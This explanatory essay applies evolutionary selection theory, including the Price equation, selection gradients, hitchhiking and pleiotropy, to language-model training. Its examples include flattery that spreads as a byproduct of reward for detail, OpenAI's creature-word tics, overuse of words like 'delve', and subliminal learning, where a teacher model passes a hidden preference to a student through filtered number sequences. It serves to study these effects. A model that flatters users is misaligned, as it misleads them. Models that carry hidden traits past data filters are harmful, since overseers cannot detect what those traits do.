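Researchers split a model into traits when they name a behaviour and build a test that scores it. The names usually come from ordinary descriptions of people and may not match how the network works. Suppose researchers count long answers and frequent caveats as two traits. Caveats make answers longer, so rewarding caveats alone could produce both, and the length would not need a separate explanation in terms of reward. The single name "refusal" could also cover two habits with different histories. A model might refuse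 one request because the request resembles dangerous ones, and another because the model learned to imitate a stock apology.

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), the machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra makes a related complaint that researchers find a neuron that responds to one kind of input, or a pattern that resembles grammar, and propose a plausible role for it without looking at how it developed. She compares some of these features to the human tailbone, because they may have helped early in training and later lost their function. Others may be side effects that never had a function. She also warns that experiments that alter a few units at a time can miss interactions between features, which is close to Gould and Lewontin's worry about splitting organisms into separate traits.

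Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* uses "spandrels" for intricate patterns that look important but may not be. Heart sounds, for example, might seem to help the heart work because they have a complex structure and can be used to predict physical exertion.

Saphra's remedy is to repeat the analysis on checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training. In a case from her own work, her coauthors had trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. The models fell into clusters that handled new data differently. The team suspected that training runs were getting trapped in one cluster or another, but one cluster might have consisted of models that needed more training. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became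 more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some other models did move to the better one. Saphra does not draw the comparison, but this result also suggests a counterpart to drift, since chance differences between runs could leave models with lasting differences in behaviour.

Saphra adds that watching a network change during training is not enough for causal claims, which still require interventions.

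## Measuring selection: covariance with reward and direct effect

Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists told stories about selection without checking them. Four years later, the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed a way to measure selection. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, describes their method as a constructive answer to Gould and Lewontin's spandrels paper. Among the measured traits, it separates those that helped animals succeed from those that merely accompanied success. The same calculation works on a language model's answers, with reward in place of survival.

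### The Price equation

The starting point is an equation that Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, introduced as part of a mathematical treatment of selection in general. In its usual form it is

change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz).

Here z is the value of a trait, such as tail length, and w is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with high values of z tend to have more offspring than average, and negative if they tend to have fewer. The second term is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by fitness. If offspring don't differ from their parents, this term is zero and the covariance is the whole change.

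For example, four lizards with tails of 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring respectively, each with exactly its parent's tail length. The average number of offspring is one, so each lizard's relative fitness equals its number of offspring. The parents' mean tail length is 2.5 centimetres. The offspring have tails of 2, 3, 4 and 4 centimetres, which average 3.25. The covariance of relative fitness (w) and tail length (z) is the mean of w times z (3.25) minus the product of the two means (1 × 2.5), or 0.75, which is how much the mean tail length rose.

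Biologists call this covariance the selection differential, S. It measures what Sober called selection of a trait. We cannot tell from a differential of 0.75 whether long tails helped the lizards, because the long-tailed ones may also have been bigger, and their size may have helped them instead.

### Separating direct from indirect selection

In *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, Lande and Arnold (1983) dealt with this problem by analysing several traits at once. With two traits, the differential of the first is

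S₁ = P₁₁ · b₁ + P₁₂ · b₂.

P₁₁ is the variance of the first trait, and P₁₂ is its covariance with the second. The selection gradients, b₁ and b₂, are the changes in relative fitness that go with a one-unit change in each trait when the other stays the same. The first product is direct selection on the first trait, and the second is indirect selection through its correlation with the other trait.

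For any number of traits, the equations become S = Pb, where P is the table of the traits' variances and covariances. Researchers can observe S and P, so they solve for the gradients as b = P⁻¹S. This is ordinary multiple regression of relative fitness on the traits.

Direct and indirect selection can act in opposite directions. After a storm, Arnold collected 94 bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 of them alive. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) gives the results in standard deviations. The differential for the thorax, the middle part of the body, was −0.06, so survivors had very slightly smaller thoraxes than the average before the storm. But the gradient for the thorax was +0.58, so bugs with larger thoraxes were more likely to survive than bugs with smaller thoraxes but the same wing size and other measurements.

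Most of the difference comes from selection on wing size. Wing size had a gradient of −0.74 and a correlation of 0.71 with thorax size, so selection against large wings contributed 0.71 × −0.74, or about −0.53, to the thorax differential. The two other measured traits contributed about −0.12. Adding the direct effect of 0.58 gives −0.07, which agrees with the observed differential apart from rounding. A biologist looking only at the differential would have concluded that thorax size hardly mattered.

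Another case involves Galápagos finches that survived a drought in 1977. *Selection on Multiple Traits* (CSHL Press) reports that every trait measured increased, including beak length. The gradients showed selection for heavier birds and deeper beaks, but gave no evidence of selection for longer beaks. Beak length may have increased only because it correlated with weight and beak depth. There was also separate evidence of selection for deeper beaks, since birds that had them could crack the large seeds that remained late in the drought.

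### The same covariance in a language model

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for their exact solution to penalised training. With k for the strength of optimisation (1/β in the earlier notation), that solution multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k·r)/Z, where r is the answer's reward and Z is the average of e^(k·r) over the base policy's answers. Their Theorem 1 states that for any measure g of behaviour that stays within fixed bounds, such as whether an answer is flattering,

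average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / Z.

The covariance is taken over the answers the base policy would give to one prompt. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it occurs disproportionately in answers with high e^(k·r).

The theorem has the same form as Price's selection term. The factor e^(k·r)/Z multiplies each answer's probability under the base policy, and it averages to one across that policy's answers, as relative fitness does across a population. Price's second term is zero because an answer's text stays the same when its probability changes. Treating the factor as relative fitness is an inference from the two formulas, since Shapira and colleagues derive their formula directly from the exact solution.

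The step from biology to learning has some independent support. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to write natural selection and many learning algorithms, including gradient descent, in one form. He applies it to a network's parameters, whereas Theorem 1 concerns the answers. He describes the result as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis, so we cannot use it to determine which behaviours a particular reward favours.

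When k is small, the change is approximately k · Cov(g, r), so the covariance with the reward itself is enough to predict its direction. This makes the theorem easy to combine with Lande and Arnold's method, because one can calculate the differentials and gradients from a sample of answers and their scores.

### Detail and flattery

Suppose a model's answers to a prompt can be detailed, flattering, both, or neither. The base policy tends to produce the two properties together, so 40% of its answers have both and 40% have neither. The reward is 1 for detailed answers and 0 for all others, whether or not they are flattering.

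Let k be ln 4, or about 1.39, so that e^(k·r) is 4 for detailed answers and 1 for the rest. Half of the base policy's answers are detailed, so Z is 2.5. Training multiplies the probability of each detailed answer by 4/2.5, or 1.6, and the probability of every other answer by 0.4.

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and flattering | 0.40 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
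| Detailed only | 0.10 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Flattering only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Detail rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and flattery from 0.50 to 0.68. Theorem 1 gives the same increase for flattery, because the covariance of flattery with e^(k·r) is 0.45, and 0.45 divided by 2.5 is 0.18.

To separate the two traits, we can first take their covariances with the reward, which are 0.25 for detail and 0.15 for flattery. These are the differentials. Each trait has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance with each other is 0.15. If b(D) and b(F) are the gradients for detail and flattery, Lande and Arnold's equations become

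0.25 = 0.25 · b(D) + 0.15 · b(F)

0.15 = 0.15 · b(D) + 0.25 · b(F).

The solution is b(D) = 1 and b(F) = 0. If we used the factor e^(k·r)/Z instead of the reward, the differentials for detail and flattery would be 0.30 and 0.18, which are the actual changes, and the gradients would be 1.2 and 0. Flattery has no direct effect in either version. In Sober's terms, there was selection of flattery but no selection for it, because it spread as a byproduct of the reward for detail.

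Flattery increases only because the base policy tends to combine the two traits. If they were independent, each of the four kinds of answer would have a probability of 0.25. With the same reward and k, the two detailed kinds would rise to 0.40 each and the other two would fall to 0.10 each. Detail would still reach 0.80, but flattery would stay at 0.50.

Suppose we train the original base policy with a different reward, which ignores detail and gives 0.6 for flattery. Flattery's covariance with this reward is again 0.15, and training raises the frequency of flattery to about 0.70. Someone who measured only this frequency would see almost the same increase under both rewards, though flattery is a byproduct under the first and a rewarded trait under the second. Measuring the frequency of detail would help distinguish the two cases, because it rises to 0.80 under the first reward and only to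 about 0.62 under the second.

### When the gradient misleads

A regression can hold a trait fixed only if someone has measured it. In the example, a researcher who recorded flattery but not detail would divide flattery's differential of 0.15 by its variance of 0.25 and get a gradient of 0.6. Flattery has the same gradient under the second reward, which directly rewards it, so leaving detail out of the regression makes a byproduct look like a rewarded trait.

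Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) describe a trade-off between the two kinds of measurement. A trait's covariance with fitness includes the effects of every correlated trait, even those nobody has thought of, but cannot separate them. Selection gradients separate these effects, but only among the traits in the study. For a language model, the possible traits include anything a reward model could respond to, and researchers cannot know that their list of traits is complete.

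Measurement errors cause a similar problem. *Determination of selection gradients using multiple regression versus Structural Equation Modeling (SEM)* (1995) warns that they can severely distort gradients when traits are correlated. Suppose a classifier that labels answers as detailed or not mislabels a random 10% of them. Under the first reward, the gradient for detail falls from 1 to about 0.67, and the gradient for flattery rises from 0 to about 0.28, because the flattery label carries information about detail that the faulty detail label has lost. Collecting more answers would not remove this error, because it comes from the labels.

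If the two traits always occur together, the calculation fails completely. When half of the base policy's answers are both detailed and flattering and the other half are neither, both equations become

0.25 = 0.25 · b(D) + 0.25 · b(F).

Any two gradients that add up to 1 satisfy this equation, so P has no inverse and the data cannot determine which solution is correct. A very high correlation is nearly as bad in practice, because the estimates then depend on the few answers in which the traits diverge. *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* lists extreme correlation and unmeasured influences on fitness among the main obstacles to interpreting gradients.

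Experiments can create the missing combinations. Svensson describes how Malte Andersson tested whether long tails help male widowbirds attract mates. Males in good condition might both grow long tails and mate more often, so a correlation between the two would have been weak evidence. Andersson cut and glued tail feathers to change their length, and longer tails did increase mating success. Rescoring edited answers, as in the earlier test of politeness and correctness, separates traits in the same way for a reward model. Svensson also reports that early critics advised treating a gradient as a provisional hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. That advice seems right for language models too, especially since answers are much easier to alter than animals' traits.

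### Effects that pass through another trait

Biologists often equate the gradient with selection for a trait and the differential with selection of it. Morrissey (2014), in *Selection and evolution of causally-covarying traits*, argues that equating the gradient with selection for a trait is wrong when one trait affects another. He used records of 1,284 female Soay sheep on the Scottish islands of St Kilda to study which lambs survived their first winter. A lamb's weight in August had a substantial direct effect on survival, while its birth weight had a very small one. In his model, however, lambs heavier at birth were also heavier in August, which helped them survive.

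The gradient holds August weight fixed, which removes most of the benefit of a high birth weight and makes birth weight look nearly irrelevant. Morrissey therefore defines an extended gradient, which adds a trait's effects through other traits to its direct effect. He considers this closer to Sober's idea of selection for a trait. Sober's definition supports him, since it requires that having the trait causes success, but not that it does so directly.

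The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. Suppose a reward model gives one point for every hundred words and nothing for caveats as such. In a regression that includes length, caveats have a gradient of zero. But adding a fifty-word caveat to an answer raises its score by half a point, so there is selection for caveats, and it would be wrong to call them a byproduct because their gradient is zero. Flattery in the earlier example is different because adding a compliment to a vague answer does not make the answer detailed, so it does not raise the score.

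To interpret a gradient of zero, one therefore has to know whether the traits in the regression merely occur together or one produces the other. The regression cannot distinguish these cases, because both can produce the same correlations.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 assumes that the reward stays fixed and that training reaches the best possible policy. Shapira and colleagues note that real training only approximates this, and that limits on data, model capacity and computing power could change the predicted effects. In their experiments on sycophancy, the difference in average reward still predicted the direction of change. They also prove a covariance formula for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. This formula is exact in practice too, because best-of-N sampling selects among finished answers without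 changing the network.

The direction of change can depend on how strong the optimisation is. Suppose that half of a model's answers are flattering, that 90% of these have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3, and that every other answer has a reward of 0.5. Flattering answers have the lower average reward, 0.3, so weak optimisation, with k at 0.1, reduces their share from 50% to 49.6%. But with k at 1, their share rises to about 64%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few flattering answers with a reward of 3. Shapira and colleagues warn of this possibility, so covariance with the raw reward reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

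The theorem also applies to each prompt separately. Training changes the probabilities of answers to a prompt but not how often the prompt comes up, so differences between prompts do not count as selection. Suppose a model always gives detailed, flattering answers to poetry questions, which always receive a reward of 1, and short, plain answers to arithmetic questions, which always receive 0. Flattery and reward are perfectly correlated across the pooled answers. But flattery does not vary among the answers to any one prompt, so the covariance is zero for every prompt and the theorem predicts no change. Researchers should therefore calculate the covariance within each prompt before averaging across prompts.

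The covariance also depends on which model produced the answers. According to Svensson, the biologist Alan Grafen objected that Lande and Arnold's method detects selection in progress, whereas most biologists want to know whether a trait is an adaptation. Svensson thinks the contrast is less sharp than Grafen suggests, but it is useful here. If training on the reward for detail continued until 99% of answers were detailed, the covariance between detail and reward would fall to about 0.01. Someone who sampled only the finished model could conclude that there was hardly any selection of detail, even though the reward for detail is why nearly all its answers are detailed. Theorem 1 avoids this problem by using the base policy's answers.

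The theorem leaves out the network's shared parameters, so it implies that flattery stays at exactly 0.50 when detail and flattery are independent. In a real network, rewarding detail could make the model more or less flattering even if the two traits had never occurred together more often than chance.

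## Hitchhiking: traits that occur together with what is rewarded

In the earlier example of a reward for detail, flattery became more common only because the model's detailed answers also tended to be flattering. Geneticists use the term "hitchhiking" for the equivalent process in a population.

### A neutral gene beside a useful one

An allele, one of the variants of a gene, can spread without helping the individuals that carry it. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, analysed how an allele can get "a lift in frequency from selection acting on a neighbouring allele". In their simplest model, a useful mutation arises in one individual. A second gene nearby on the same chromosome has two alleles, *A* and *a*, neither of which affects survival. The first carrier of the mutation happens to have *a*. Descendants that inherit the mutation tend to inherit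 *a* with it, so *a* becomes common as the mutation spreads.

A survives only through recombination, in which chromosomes exchange segments and some offspring end up with both the mutation and A. When little of A is left at the end, the fraction of its original frequency that remains is about

(c/s) · ln N.

Here c is the chance per generation that recombination separates the two genes, s is the advantage the mutation gives, and N is the size of the population. If N is one million, s is 10% and c is 1 in 10,000, A keeps about 1.4% of its original frequency. If c is ten times larger, A keeps about 13%. The effect is therefore strongest between genes that are close together, because recombination separates them less often.

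In Sober's terms, there was selection of allele a but no selection for it. If the mutation had first arisen in a carrier of A, A would have spread instead. *The effect of hitch-hiking on neutral genealogies* (Barton, 1998) describes the hitchhiker as the allele that "chanced to be associated" with the mutation.

### One score for every token

Maynard Smith and Haigh wrote only about genes, so applying their idea to language models is an inference. A model's answer corresponds to the chromosome because everything in it shares one score.

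A model writes an answer one token at a time. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the policy-gradient rule splits into one term per token:

change in parameters = η · (r − r̄) · Σ ∇ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

Here r is the answer's score and r̄ is the baseline. The same number, r − r̄, multiplies every term. If a 200-token answer scores 3 and the baseline is 2, every token gets a multiplier of +1, so a superfluous "certainly" at the start gets the same multiplier as the tokens that state the correct fact.

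*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) points out that this practice implicitly assumes every token contributed equally to the result. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query that names a nonexistent table. The penalty for that one mistake also applies to the whole response, and credit from other rewards can outweigh it.

Some algorithms divide the credit more finely. *ASTERISM* (2026) lists several, including the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. PPO trains a second predictor, called a value function, to give each token its own share of the credit. Other methods score intermediate steps or update only some of the tokens. These methods can reduce hitchhiking, but a value function learns from the same scores, so it may also credit a word just because high-scoring text usually follows it.

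### Accidental and systematic companions

Over many updates, a word that had no effect on the score stays reinforced only if it occurs more often in high-scoring answers than in others.

Suppose half of a model's answers are playful, and the reward is 1 for playful answers and 0 for the rest. With a baseline of 0.5, every word in a playful answer gets a credit of +0.5 and every word in the others gets −0.5. A word that occurs in 10% of both kinds will appear in about 50 playful answers and 50 others in a sample of 1,000. Its credits cancel on average, but chance typically leaves a total of about +5 or −5, which is 0.005 per answer in size. In a sample of 100,000, that typically falls to about 0.0005 per answer.

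Suppose another word occurs in 10% of playful answers and 2% of the others. In 1,000 answers it gets 50 credits of +0.5 and 10 of −0.5, for a total of 20, or 0.02 per answer. With 100,000 answers the average is more precise but still 0.02, because the word is more common in this model's playful answers. This average is the covariance between the word's presence and the reward.

Fresh answers thus have a similar effect to recombination, since some are playful without containing the word. But averaging needs a reasonable number of good answers. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, training strengthens every habit in that attempt, including unnecessary ones that a second solution might have lacked. This case is the closest counterpart to a mutation that arises in a single individual.

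### OpenAI's creature words

The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models are the best-documented case of a verbal habit that spread during training. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

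Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. That setting added a prompt telling the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as a response without that setting.

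The prompt partly explained this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

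This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI found that over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI also explained that such a habit can re-enter training when developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, because a later model learns to imitate any tics they contain. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tic words, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

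OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the prompt twice instructed the model not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

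### Whether there was selection for goblins

The developers were aiming for playfulness, and the goblins were a byproduct of it. Whether the goblins were also a byproduct with respect to the reward signal depends on whether including one raised an answer's score.

OpenAI explains the creature metaphors in two ways that are not equivalent. It writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which suggests selection for the metaphors. But it also describes a feedback loop in which the playful style is rewarded and some of the rewarded answers contain the metaphors, which sounds like hitchhiking.

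The audit is consistent with both accounts. Codex compared answers to the same task, so the result cannot be due to some tasks producing both more goblins and higher scores. But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI did not report rescoring an answer after changing only the creature word.

Sober's test would require edits of that kind, scored with the Nerdy reward. Suppose an answer calls a software bug "a little goblin in the code". One edit would replace the goblin with an equally playful image, such as a sulky teapot, and another would replace the whole metaphor with "a bug". If the teapot version scored lower than the original, training selected for creatures in particular. If the teapot version scored the same and the plain version scored lower, training selected for playful metaphors. Goblins would then have raised scores by making answers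 more playful, as caveats can by making answers longer, but the model would have used goblins rather than teapots because of its existing habits or chance. Goblins would be pure hitchhikers only if the plain version scored as well as the original.

The test's result would probably vary between answers. In nearly a quarter of the datasets, the Nerdy reward did not score answers with creatures higher than answers without them, and adding a fourth metaphor to a paragraph that already has three may not increase the reward.

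The edits are unnecessary for ordinary conversations, because the Nerdy reward did not score answers given without the Nerdy prompt. Goblins spread to those answers as a byproduct of training under the Nerdy prompt, even if the reward directly favoured goblins under that prompt. Hitchhiking within an answer cannot explain this spread, which probably depended on parameters that the two kinds of conversation share. Such spread is not inevitable. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to mention goblins under various system prompts. The mentions spread widely after training under "You are a helpful assistant" but stayed closely tied to some of the other prompts.

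Supervised fine-tuning uses another signal, the loss from predicting example answers. Wherever an answer contains "goblin", the model lowers this loss by predicting the word. The word is therefore a rewarded trait relative to this loss, even if it first got into the examples by hitchhiking. OpenAI did not measure how much the fine-tuning examples contributed to the goblins in GPT-5.5, so we cannot tell from their persistence which signal sustained them.

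### "Delve" and "nuanced"

A better-known habit is the overuse of words such as "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) studied 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They listed 50 words whose use rose sharply between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They also had GPT-3.5 write new versions of about 10,000 abstracts from 2020, and kept the 21 words on their list that it used significantly more often than the originals did. The largest increase was for "delves", which rose about 6,700%, from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024.

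To look for the cause, they measured how hard the abstracts were for two versions of Meta's Llama 2 to predict. For the base version, human and GPT-3.5 abstracts were about equally hard (1.62 and 1.63). For the chat version, which had also gone through fine-tuning and RLHF, GPT-3.5's were clearly easier (0.89, against 1.05 for the human ones). This suggests that the cause lies in the later training stages, but it doesn't single out RLHF. The difference could also come from features of GPT-3.5's writing other than the 21 words.

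They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without these words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspected that some participants had learned to associate the word with AI. They also thought that forcing GPT-3.5 to use particular words had made some abstracts worse.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 half-abstracts, and recorded which words the tuned version used more. "Nuanced" rose the most, from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million. They then had the tuned model write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords, and discarded those that contained any of the 21 notorious words. From the rest they selected 30 pairs of similar length,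 in which one abstract had many of the newly identified words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people to rate the pairs, mostly from Africa because companies often hire raters in the Global South. After careless participants were excluded, 4,039 ratings remained, and in 52.4% of them the participant preferred the abstract with more of the words.

Juzek and Ward argue that a preference this slight can become entrenched when training applies it at scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model given earlier, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a lead of 0.096 points. In the exact solution to penalised training, with β at 0.05, that lead multiplies the odds of the word-heavy abstract relative to the other by about 6.8. A slight preference could therefore be enough to cause the overuse in Llama, though this calculation doesn't show that it did.

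Participants seemed to dislike "nuanced", the word that had increased most, which fits poorly with Juzek and Ward's explanation. In pairs where the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of ratings favoured that abstract, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had. If so, their reaction is weak evidence about the raters whose choices trained Llama.

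The design also doesn't isolate the trait being studied, a gap it shares with OpenAI's audit. The two abstracts in a pair were separate texts, and Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the ones with more of the tested words may have had other features that people liked, such as certain sentence patterns. Changing only "underscores" to "shows" in a single abstract would test the word's effect more directly.

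Juzek and Ward call the overuse of certain words "an accidental byproduct" of efforts to align models with human preferences. They also suggest that hurried raters may treat those words as a sign of quality. If so, raters chose responses because of the words, which makes the words rewarded traits relative to the raters' choices. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) still regard the mechanism as unsettled, and they found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

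The habit also appears in other languages. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), Juzek later compared GPT-4.1's writing with human news text in 34 languages and found that the model overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24 of them. If the raters mostly compared English texts, their taste for particular English words could not explain this unless training on English also changed how the model writes in other languages.

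## Pleiotropy: dispositions that share parameters

Goblins spread to answers that the Nerdy reward never scored, probably because many of the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. Geneticists call it "pleiotropy" when one gene affects several traits. *Self-adaptive exploration in evolutionary search* extends the term to search algorithms in which changing one variable alters many features of a candidate solution. In a language model, pleiotropy means that one set of parameters produces several dispositions, so training one disposition shifts the others.

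A hitchhiking trait stops spreading once it is no longer correlated with the rewarded trait in the training data. In the earlier example, flattery stopped rising with detail when it was equally common among detailed and plain answers. But if some of the parameters that make answers detailed also make them flattering, rewarding detail will increase flattery even without that correlation.

Similarly, recombination separates neighbouring genes in a population over many generations, but it cannot separate two effects of a single gene.

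### Lande's equation

The selection gradients in Lande and Arnold's method describe how traits affect success within one generation. Predicting the next generation also requires knowing which differences offspring inherit. Lande combined the two in an equation he published in 1979:

change in trait means = Gb.

Here b is the list of selection gradients, and G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. The earlier table P covered all differences between individuals, including those that come from food or weather, whereas G covers only inherited ones. For two traits the equation becomes

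change in trait 1 = G₁₁ · b₁ + G₁₂ · b₂

change in trait 2 = G₁₂ · b₁ + G₂₂ · b₂.

If trait 2 has no direct effect on success, b₂ is zero, but the trait still changes by G₁₂ · b₁.

In a field experiment, Stinchcombe and colleagues grew 12 morning glories from each of 50 inbred lines. Plants that flowered earlier produced more seeds, with a selection gradient of about −0.099 per day. The gradient for a plant's final size was practically zero. Yet they predicted that final size would fall by 8.6 leaves in the next generation, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 20.9. The genetic covariance between flowering time and final size was 88.4, and multiplying it by −0.099 gives a fall of about 8.8 leaves, so nearly all of the predicted change came from selection on flowering time.

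A genetic covariance can come from pleiotropy or from separate genes that plants tend to inherit together. Biologists can distinguish the two by breeding the plants for many generations and checking whether recombination weakens the covariance.

G also limits what selection can achieve. According to *Method of Moments Estimation of High-Dimensional Covariance Using a Parametric Model* (2026), combinations of traits with little genetic variation should evolve slowly or not at all. If almost every early-flowering line is small, selection for plants that are both early and large has little variation to act on.

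### The counterpart in a network

To write a similar equation for a network, we can measure each behaviour with a number that depends on the parameters, such as the log probability of a flattering answer to some prompt. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of behaviours 1 and 2 with respect to the parameters. If a training step of size η follows g₁, behaviour 2 changes by approximately

η · ⟨g₁, g₂⟩.

The brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive if the gradients point in similar directions, zero if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in opposing directions. When it is negative, training behaviour 1 suppresses behaviour 2. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives the exact formula for a language model, which adds a correction roughly proportional to the square of η, so the approximation is good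 for small steps.

The table of these inner products is called the neural tangent kernel. *Towards a Phenomenological Understanding of Neural Networks* (2023) describes each entry as showing how the network's response to one input will change in relation to its response to another.

Suppose the reward rises by b₁ for each unit of behaviour 1 and by b₂ for each unit of behaviour 2. The training step is then η · (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂), and taking its inner product with each gradient gives

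change in behaviours = η · Kb,

where K is the tangent kernel for the two behaviours. This has the same form as Lande's equation, with K in the place of G.

Several writers have connected Lande's equation with machine learning. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) calls it "literally gradient ascent". *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) compares an organism's genotype to a network's weights. Vanchurin calculates the covariances between traits from the covariances between genes and how strongly each trait responds to each gene. If genes varied independently and by equal amounts, his formula would reduce to inner products of gradients, as in the tangent kernel. Vanchurin does not mention the kernel, so substituting it for G is an inference from the formulas.

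Another difference is that G describes variation among the members of a population, whereas K describes a single network. Frank offers a way to relate them. In his account, a covariance table rescales the direction of change, and when a population narrows to a single point, another rescaling rule takes its place. Plain gradient descent treats every parameter alike, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales each parameter separately, and this rescaling enters the inner product between the two gradients. The same network and reward could therefore produce somewhat different byproducts under different training algorithms.

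### Why a narrow change costs more

In a hypothetical network with two parameters, behaviour 1 has the gradient (1, 0) and behaviour 2 has the gradient (0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6.

| Step | Change in behaviour 1 | Change in behaviour 2 | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

The first step is the shortest one that raises behaviour 1 by 1, and it also raises behaviour 2 by 0.6. The second is the shortest one that raises behaviour 1 by 1 and leaves behaviour 2 unchanged. It is 25% longer because it must also change the second parameter, which has no effect on behaviour 1, to cancel the effect on behaviour 2.

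The narrow step gets longer quickly as the gradients become more alike. For two gradients of length 1 with inner product c, its length is 1/√(1 − c²). It is about 2.3 times as long as the broad step at c = 0.9, and about 7.1 times as long at c = 0.99. If the gradients are identical, no small step can change one behaviour without changing the other.

A reward that depends only on behaviour 1 produces the broad step, because gradient descent follows g₁. Behaviour 2 is then a byproduct, even if the two behaviours never occurred in the same answer. With η = 1, producing the narrow step would require a reward that rises by about 1.56 per unit of behaviour 1 and falls by about 0.94 per unit of behaviour 2. Developers can't add such a penalty unless they know which behaviour to penalise.

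The calculation covers one small step. Gradients change during training, so two behaviours that move together at first may later separate.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A teacher model that prefers a particular animal generates sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any explicit reference to the animal. A student model trained on the sequences develops a preference for the same animal.

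Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theory behind this. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, then under certain conditions training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. The changes that gave the teacher its animal preference also altered which numbers it writes, so a student that learns to predict those numbers acquires the preference too. The student's preference is a byproduct of reducing the loss on the numbers. It cannot have hitchhiked in the usual sense, because the sequences contain no animals.

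Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent initialisations, the random parameter values from which pretraining starts. Tang and colleagues tested this more closely with versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They measured how much more probable the teacher's animal became in a student than in control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs |
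|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialisation, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialisation, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared initialisation is therefore not necessary, but it helped a great deal in Pythia. It seems to have mattered less in OLMo, another family of open models, where pairs that shared only an initialisation had a median increase of 2.1 points, compared with 3.4 for pairs that shared only their pretraining text.

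By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. The two results may be compatible, because Tang and colleagues searched a large set of training runs for any that exceeded every control, and so could detect small effects that appear in only some runs.

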